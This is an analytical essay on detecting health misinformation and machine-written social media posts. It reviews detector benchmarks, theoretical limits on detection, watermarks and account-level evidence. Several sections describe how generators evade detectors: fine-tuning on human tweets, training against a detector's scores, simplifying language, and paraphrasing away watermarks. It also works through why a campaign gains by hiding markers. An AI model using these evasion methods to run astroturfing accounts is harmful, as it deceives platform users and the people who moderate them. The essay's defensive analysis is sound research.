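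Current models can recall much of the relevant medicine but are much worse at applying it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scored ten models from 0 to 1 on items written by physicians. The models scored 0.975 to 0.997 on knowledge of medical guidelines but 0.18 to 0.45 on real-world laboratory cases. In those cases, they averaged 0.77 for identifying the clinical information and 0.17 for matching it to evidence. The materials were in Chinese and concerned clinical work, so the scores do not measure how well models check social media posts, but they suggest that claims settled by an official guideline will be much easier to check than claims about a particular patient.

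New outbreaks pose a different problem, because in the first weeks there may be no good evidence about how a disease spreads or what treats it. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) allows for this by letting models label a health claim as supported, contradicted or unaddressed. "Unaddressed" is the correct label for many early rumours, including ones that later prove true, so a platform would still have to decide what to do with them. Looking up the literature can also distract a model, as the paper's title indicates, and studies of a similar but older disease seem likely to cause such mistakes.

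Checking each sentence can also fail when a writer arranges true facts to mislead. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 9,800 are vaccinated against measles. An outbreak infects 100 of the 200 unvaccinated people and 147 of the vaccinated ones. The statement "Most people who caught measles were vaccinated" is true, because 147 of the 247 patients, or 60%, were vaccinated. But the risk was 50% without the vaccine and 1.5% with it, so vaccination cut the risk by 97%. To catch the deception, the checker has to notice the implied conclusion that the vaccine doesn't work and check that too.

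References can mislead in a similar way. A writer might cite five papers about a treatment without mentioning that they all report the same trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that language models give too much credit to such repeated evidence, and its title suggests that recognising the shared trial does not solve the problem.

Personal stories may be the hardest to check. If a mother writes that her son had a seizure two days after a vaccination, no medical database can show whether it happened. A checker can compare how often seizures occur with and without that vaccine, but this does not establish what caused the boy's seizure. The story may also mislead the checker if it is a language model. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) found that narrative, subjective misinformation misled models more in reasoning-heavy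 tasks, while formal misinformation misled them more when they only had to match facts. A platform could add information about the vaccine's known risks below the mother's post, but it would have no evidence for labelling her story false.

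## Generators that imitate real users or are trained against a detector

Astroturfing creates a false impression of widespread support or opposition. If one operator uses a language model to run 200 accounts, each posing as a mother whose son had a seizure after a vaccination, readers will probably conclude that such seizures are common. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) point out in *When Detection Fails* that the opinions in such a campaign need not be false, because the deception is in how many people appear to hold them. A fact-checker may never learn whether a particular seizure happened, but a platform may be able to learn whether the mother exists. Authorship detectors therefore suit this problem better than veracity detectors do, provided they still work when the operator wants the posts to look human.

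### Imitations of 6,326 people

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues collected 73,521 Reddit and Telegram messages by 6,326 people in 17 languages for *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026). Two open models then replied to the same discussions in the style of the same people, which produced 263,594 pairs, each matching a real message with an imitation. The team tested its detectors on people who were not in the training data, so a detector could not succeed by recognising individuals.

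For a harder test, they used Fox8-23, an existing collection of Twitter accounts that had posted text from language models. Its makers found these accounts because some of the accounts' messages revealed that they were bots.

The table gives the AUC of four detectors. Binoculars needs no training examples and measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. The next two were trained on the imitations. One uses only hand-built linguistic features, and the other uses a multilingual version of RoBERTa. OSM-Det was trained on a different collection of machine-written text.

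| Detector | Single posts, study's own data | Single posts, real bots | Whole accounts, study's own data | Whole accounts, real bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.754 | 0.688 |
| Linguistic features | 0.858 | 0.602 | 0.960 | 0.907 |
| RoBERTa | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.993 | 0.972 |
| OSM-Det | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.626 | 0.861 |

On single posts by real bots, the linguistic features did only a little better than guessing. The reason is probably distribution shift, because the detectors were trained on text from other platforms and generators. Better disguise is unlikely, since these bots are older than the imitations and had already revealed that they were bots. RoBERTa reached an AUC of 0.714, but if its scores for bot and human posts follow normal distributions of equal variance, it would catch only about 6% of the bots' posts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

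Averaging a detector's scores over all of an account's posts greatly improved detection. mBERT, another multilingual network, did best on the real bots, rising from 0.720 to 0.989. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it would catch about 82% of bots while wrongly flagging 1% of people. In a group of 10,000 accounts that included 100 bots, it would flag about 82 bots and 99 people. That is accurate enough to choose accounts for a closer look but not to ban them automatically, and Trokhymovych and colleagues say that a human should review any punishment.

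Imitation also got better with bigger models and more information. The AUC of the linguistic features was 0.901 for the smaller generator and 0.817 for the larger one. The AUC fell by the same amount when the generators could see how a person had replied in similar discussions. RoBERTa's AUC fell much less in both comparisons. Good imitation therefore seems to remove hand-built markers first.

### Different datasets, different markers

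A marker-based detector would be easier to trust if the same markers identified machine writing everywhere. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using two large collections of human and machine text, PAN CLEF and COLING. They trained classifiers on 30 linguistic features from each collection and measured which features most influenced the classifiers' decisions.

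On PAN CLEF, which includes a lot of fiction, the most influential feature was the variety of parts of speech. On COLING, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how compressible the text was, which is a sign of repetition. One classifier scored an F1 of 0.97 on PAN CLEF and 0.67 on COLING.

These scores understate the failure. About 63% of the COLING test texts were machine-written, so labelling every text as machine-written would score 0.77. All four classifiers trained on PAN CLEF scored below that. The best classifier trained on COLING itself scored about 0.80, but the published error counts show that it did so while wrongly flagging 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%) as machine-written.

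The detector trained on COLING flags three-quarters of human writing, so it will tend to miss few machine texts. In the tests on newer generators, it missed only 3% of texts by GPT-5.2, while the detector trained on PAN CLEF missed 23%. Yet it missed 18% of texts by Gemini 3 Pro, while the PAN CLEF detector missed less than 1%.

Part of the disagreement between the two collections may come from a measurement problem. Pudasaini and colleagues define the variety of parts of speech as an entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses the different tags. With 50 tags, this entropy could not exceed about 5.6 bits. The published averages are about 2 for PAN CLEF and 12 for COLING, so they cannot be the same measure. If the classifiers used these values, the mismatch caused some of their failure on the other collection.

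The importance of paragraph count is more plausible. The machine-written texts that the COLING detector correctly flagged and the human texts it wrongly flagged both had a median of one paragraph, while the human texts it correctly classified had a median of 17. Having few paragraphs was also a marker of false tweets in To and Chun's comparison with official accounts, so a post without line breaks could look both false and machine-written.

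### Generators trained on human posts

Fine-tuning on human posts can make a model's default style more human even when no one is trying to defeat a detector. Dawkins and colleagues trained four models on ordinary tweets and had them write about 11 controversial topics, including COVID-19. They compared the models' output with 11,000 human tweets on those topics, all from before March 2022.

| Who or what judged GPT-4o's tweets | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
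|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on tweets by the same generator | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Guessing would give 50%. The first row is a best case for the defender because it assumes access to labelled text from the operator's private model, which a defender would rarely have.

The next table gives the difference in each marker on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference and a positive number means the model's tweets had more of that marker.

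| Feature | GPT-4o before fine-tuning | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions such as "don't" | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Links | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Capitals relative to small letters | −0.15 | −0.18 |

These numbers convert directly to AUC. A detector that only counted emojis would have scored 0.96 before fine-tuning and about 0.53 afterwards. The difference in hashtags reversed direction, so a detector that had learned to associate hashtags with AI text would have done worse than guessing. Only the difference in capitals stayed roughly the same, and capitals were already a weak marker.

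Trokhymovych and colleagues did not study fine-tuned generators because they expected the cost to discourage large-scale use. But Dawkins and colleagues found fine-tuning cheap and easy, so this omission is serious. The impressive results for whole accounts come from testing a weaker kind of imitation.

### Generators trained against a detector

A more direct attack trains the generator on the detector's outputs. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that this works. The researchers trained small open models to prefer text that a detector rated as human. For one model, the AUC of a detector released by OpenAI fell from 0.84 to 0.63.

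Nicks and colleagues also tested creative writing against Originality, the commercial detector that had best withstood their earlier attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 89% of the original model's texts, 32% after one round of training and 23% after a second. AUC fell less sharply, from 0.94 to 0.71, which is another reason to look at the error rates. Even a 1% false-positive rate can mean too many people are wrongly accused. They report that Vanderbilt University switched off its AI detector because of a rate of this size.

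Training against one detector often weakened others, but not always. The model trained against OpenAI's detector also cut Originality's AUC from 0.99 to 0.69, although Originality was not used in the training. GPTZero had performed poorly against the original model, and its AUC rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.63. Detectors that rely on similar features probably fail together, so running several of them may give less protection than running several that rely on different features.

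*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) found that a model trained against a detector evaded it mainly by simplifying its language, not by writing in a richer or more human way. The model had learned to produce text that the detector classifies as human, which need not resemble how people write. A narrow vocabulary was the most consistent marker of human misinformation, so simplifying a text to evade an authorship detector might make a veracity detector more likely to flag it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and health agencies also write in simple language.

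### How well the best possible detector could do

These experiments show that particular detectors fail, but they don't rule out a better one. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit that applies to every possible detector.

The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine text. Any rule that sorts texts into two piles puts some share of the machine texts and some share of the human texts in the first pile. TV is the largest difference between those two shares that any rule can produce. It is 1 if no text could come from both a human and a machine, and 0 if every text is equally likely to come from either.

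Suppose that 30% of human posts and 20% of machine posts contain an exclamation mark, and that they are otherwise identical. No rule can do better than sorting by exclamation marks, so the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine posts is 0.1. A detector that flags every post without an exclamation mark catches 80% of machine posts and wrongly flags 70% of human posts.

For any detector and any threshold, the share of machine texts caught can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. With TV = 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector catches at most 11% of machine texts.

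AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share caught against the false-positive rate. The highest curve that the rule allows starts at TV, rises in step with the false-positive rate and reaches 100% when that rate is 1 − TV. It misses only a triangle in the corner of the square, with two sides of length 1 − TV. The area is therefore:

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)² ÷ 2 = 1/2 + TV − TV² ÷ 2

For TV = 0.1, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. Many pairs of sources stay below this limit, and the exclamation-mark detector reaches only 0.55.

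| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most machine texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest accuracy on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 0.755 | 31% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 95% |

The mathematics is sound, but it does not establish how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models that imitate human text improve. They support this with a toy language and with GPT-2 models of four sizes, where the larger models came closer to human text. To make the GPT-2 calculation possible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the order of the groups. Merging words this way can only hide differences, so the true distances may be much larger than the estimates.

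The tweet dataset from Dawkins and colleagues allows a rough check with newer models. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa detected the most capable generator, GPT-4o, with 99.9% accuracy and the least capable, Llama 3.2 1B, with 99.0%. After the generators were fine-tuned on the larger set of tweets, its accuracy fell to 71.6% on GPT-4o and 83.8% on Llama. The more capable model was therefore harder to detect only after it was trained to imitate real users, since by default it did not write like the average person on Twitter.

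An accuracy of 71.6% on a balanced test also means that TV was at least 0.43, because the highest possible accuracy is (1 + TV) ÷ 2. Even the best imitations were far from indistinguishable from human tweets. We can't tell from this experiment whether a stronger detector would have found more differences or whether 71.6% was already close to the highest possible accuracy.

### Many posts from one source

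Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit but argue that it is too pessimistic because it applies to one text at a time. A platform usually has many posts from an account, and small differences add up across them.

In the exclamation mark example, if posts are independent of each other, about 30 of a human account's 100 posts will contain an exclamation mark, compared with about 20 of a machine account's. Both counts have a standard deviation of four or five. A detector that flags accounts with 24 or fewer such posts catches about 87% of machine accounts and wrongly flags about 12% of human ones. Counting over 100 posts gives an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.55 for a single post.

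*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey that covers both results, notes that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts grows. The number needed can still be large because, according to Chakraborty and colleagues, it grows in proportion to 1 ÷ TV². If machine accounts used exclamation marks in 25% of posts instead of 20%, TV would halve and reaching the same AUC would take about 430 posts.

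Some markers need far fewer posts. Suppose one machine post in ten contains a phrase that no human writes. TV is again 0.1 and the AUC for a single post is again 0.55, but after 20 posts, 88% of machine accounts have used the phrase at least once. Bots that reveal themselves with such phrases fit this pattern, which is one reason to be careful about results from Fox8-23. An adaptive generator would lose such a marker first.

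Chakraborty and colleagues also report that a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two texts instead of one. This gain is surprisingly large, since two independent texts should raise the AUC only to about 0.81 if the classifier's scores are normally distributed. Leakage might explain the rest, if the same text could appear in both a training pair and a test pair.

The argument depends on several assumptions that a social media platform may not meet.

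The posts of one account resemble each other, so each new one adds less information than the last. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent texts and find that detection remains possible but requires more texts. In the results of Trokhymovych and colleagues, mBERT's AUC was about 0.97 with 20 posts per account. If its scores follow bell curves, about ten fully independent posts would have given the same AUC.

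The theorem treats every human post as a draw from the same pool, but people's writing habits differ. Suppose that a fifth of people use exclamation marks in 10% of their posts and everyone else in 35%, which still averages 30%. A detector that flags accounts with few exclamation marks will then flag nearly everyone in the quieter group, and analyzing more of their posts will only increase its confidence in the wrong result. A better detector would use many markers and look for combinations that few people have, but people who write in an unusually formal or simple style will always be at greater risk of being wrongly flagged. Dawkins and colleagues warn that detectors may wrongly flag some groups more often, including people with different language skills.

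The best possible detector compares the probability that a human would write a text with the probability that the machine would. A real detector has to estimate these probabilities and can get the direction wrong. Nicks and colleagues drove one detector's AUC down to 0.30, with some loss of text quality, which means that it usually rated machine text as more human than human text. Averaging scores over ten independent texts from each account would lower that AUC to about 0.05, so the detector would almost always rate a bot account as more human than a real person's account.

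The theorem applies only to a set of posts known to come from the same source. An operator can spread a campaign over hundreds of accounts that post once each, or mix machine-written posts with human ones. Somebody then has to connect the accounts by other means before the theorem is useful. It doesn't help with a single student essay either, because there is only one text to examine.

A single short post from a good imitator may be impossible to classify reliably, but a long-lived account that a model runs alone will probably leave enough evidence to detect it. The most important test of the second claim, on whole accounts run by fine-tuned generators, is still missing. Trokhymovych and colleagues did not include fine-tuned generators, and Dawkins and colleagues did not group tweets by account.

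### What it costs to hide a marker

An operator will remove any marker if doing so has no drawback, but removing one that helps persuade readers also makes the text less persuasive.

Imagine a campaign of 1,000 posts for a fake cure, each of which would reach 100 people. The posts use frightening language, and 5% of the people who see one believe it. A platform introduces a detector that looks for frightening language and removes 80% of the posts. The campaign then switches to calmer posts. The detector removes only 30% of these, but only 3% of the people who see one believe it.

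| | Posts removed | Readers convinced by the remaining posts | People convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 5% | 5,000 |
| Campaign keeps the marker | 80% | 5% | 1,000 |
| Campaign hides a marker that persuades | 30% | 3% | 2,100 |
| Campaign hides a marker that doesn't persuade | 30% | 5% | 3,500 |

In both cases, the campaign convinces more people by hiding the marker. With these removal rates, it should switch to calmer posts as long as they keep more than 29% of the original posts' power to convince (0.2 ÷ 0.7). A rational operator would keep the marker only if it accounted for most of a message's effect. The detector still helps after the campaign adapts. When the marker matters to readers, hiding it leaves 2,100 people convinced instead of 3,500, so the detector has made the campaign less persuasive as well as smaller.

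Honest campaigns face the same problem. A clinic that frightens parents with accurate information about measles would lose most of its posts until it noticed and changed its style.

A generator could probably hide most of the known markers of machine authorship without making its text less persuasive. A tweet with fewer emojis, or an article with more paragraphs, seems unlikely to lose much influence. In Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues' comparison of fact-checks, style did little to predict which articles readers found persuasive. Simpler language, which Team DArgk's model used to escape detection, might even help a health message. Looking human can also be an advantage, since Karinshak and colleagues found that labelling vaccine messages as AI-written lowered their ratings.

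Hiding markers of persuasion should reduce a text's influence more than hiding other markers, because these markers are the persuasive techniques themselves. However, Modzelewski and colleagues did not measure how much influence their subtle rewrites lost.

None of the experiments on evading authorship detectors measured persuasion either, and the closest measure was fluency. Nicks and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose the more fluent and coherent of two texts, one from a model trained against OpenAI's detector and one from the original model. When training reduced the detector's AUC to 0.62, GPT-4 chose the evasive model's text 52% of the time, so evasion did not seem to reduce fluency. When further training reduced the AUC to 0.28, the figure fell to 41%. Human judges disagreed with GPT-4 about the first case, rating the evasive model's text slightly worse than the original's. There seems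 to be a trade-off between evasion and fluency that grows with further training, but it may not extend to persuasion, since readers can doubt a fluent text or believe a clumsy one.

Two other experiments give a rough idea of how much influence a generator might lose by hiding. In the study by Spitale and colleagues, GPT-3's tweets passed as human without losing credibility. In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot that concealed its intent kept a little under half of the open chatbot's advantage over an ordinary search. That figure doesn't apply to evading a detector, because concealing intent from a customer is different from concealing authorship from a program, but it does show that hiding can greatly reduce influence and still be worthwhile.

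In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could have a model rewrite accurate vaccine messages until a detector accepts them, then show randomly chosen readers either the original or the rewritten version.

### Retraining, watermarks and account-level evidence

A defender can retrain a detector whenever new generators appear. Nicks and colleagues doubt this can work, because an operator can train against each new detector, and they advise against relying on detectors at all. Trokhymovych and colleagues are more hopeful but agree that detectors need constant retraining.

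How well this works depends on how closely the defender's examples match the output of the operator's model. Dawkins and colleagues trained RoBERTa on text from several generators and tested it on the most evasive one, GPT-4o fine-tuned on the larger set of tweets.

| RoBERTa's training examples came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning on a smaller set of tweets | 69.4% |
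| The same generator as in the test | 71.9% |

Dawkins and colleagues conclude that access to closely related models is not a workable strategy. Yet the related model recovered almost nine-tenths of the improvement from the exact model. For single tweets, 69% is clearly too low, but it might be a useful starting point if a platform could combine many posts. The bigger worry is that the two generators were trained on the same tweets, and a defender would not know which texts an operator had used for training.

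A watermark is a marker that a model's developer adds deliberately, unlike the accidental markers that other methods search for. In a common design, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step, and the model is slightly more likely to choose green ones. Readers don't notice, but a program that has the rule can count the green words.

If half of all words are green by chance and a watermarked model uses 70%, a post of 22 words will have about 15 green words instead of 11. That is less than two standard deviations above the human average, so the evidence is weak. Over ten such posts, the difference grows to about six standard deviations, which is very strong evidence. Sadasivan and colleagues note that a watermark can push TV close to 1, which raises the limit on detection.

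A watermark doesn't help persuade anyone, however, so an operator loses little by removing it. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, repeated paraphrasing by another model reduced the share of watermarked passages detected from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. But human raters thought only 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well, and in a health message a changed dose or a lost "not" could matter. The researchers also made other text look watermarked, so a positive result doesn't prove that the watermarking model wrote it.

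Often there is no watermark to remove. Nicks and colleagues point out that watermarking works only if every strong model has a watermark. A single strong model with freely available weights defeats it, because whoever runs the model on their own computer decides whether to add one. Watermarking would then make it easy to identify a clinic that drafts its reminders with a commercial chatbot, but not someone posting as 200 invented mothers.

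Operators find it harder to hide evidence about accounts, because not all of it comes from the wording. Dawkins and colleagues suggest combining text with user names, photographs, posting frequency and signs that groups of accounts act together. To avoid these signals, an operator has to post more slowly, vary the accounts and keep them apart, which limits how many accounts they can run. Platforms still have this data, but Trokhymovych and colleagues note that they have made much of it difficult for outside researchers to obtain.

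Even a perfect account-level detector would not establish whether a health claim is true. Some of the accounts it found would belong to health departments that use a model to answer questions, or to people who use one to write in a second language. But authorship does matter for the invented mothers, unlike for the measles reminder, because their stories count as evidence only if somebody lived through them.
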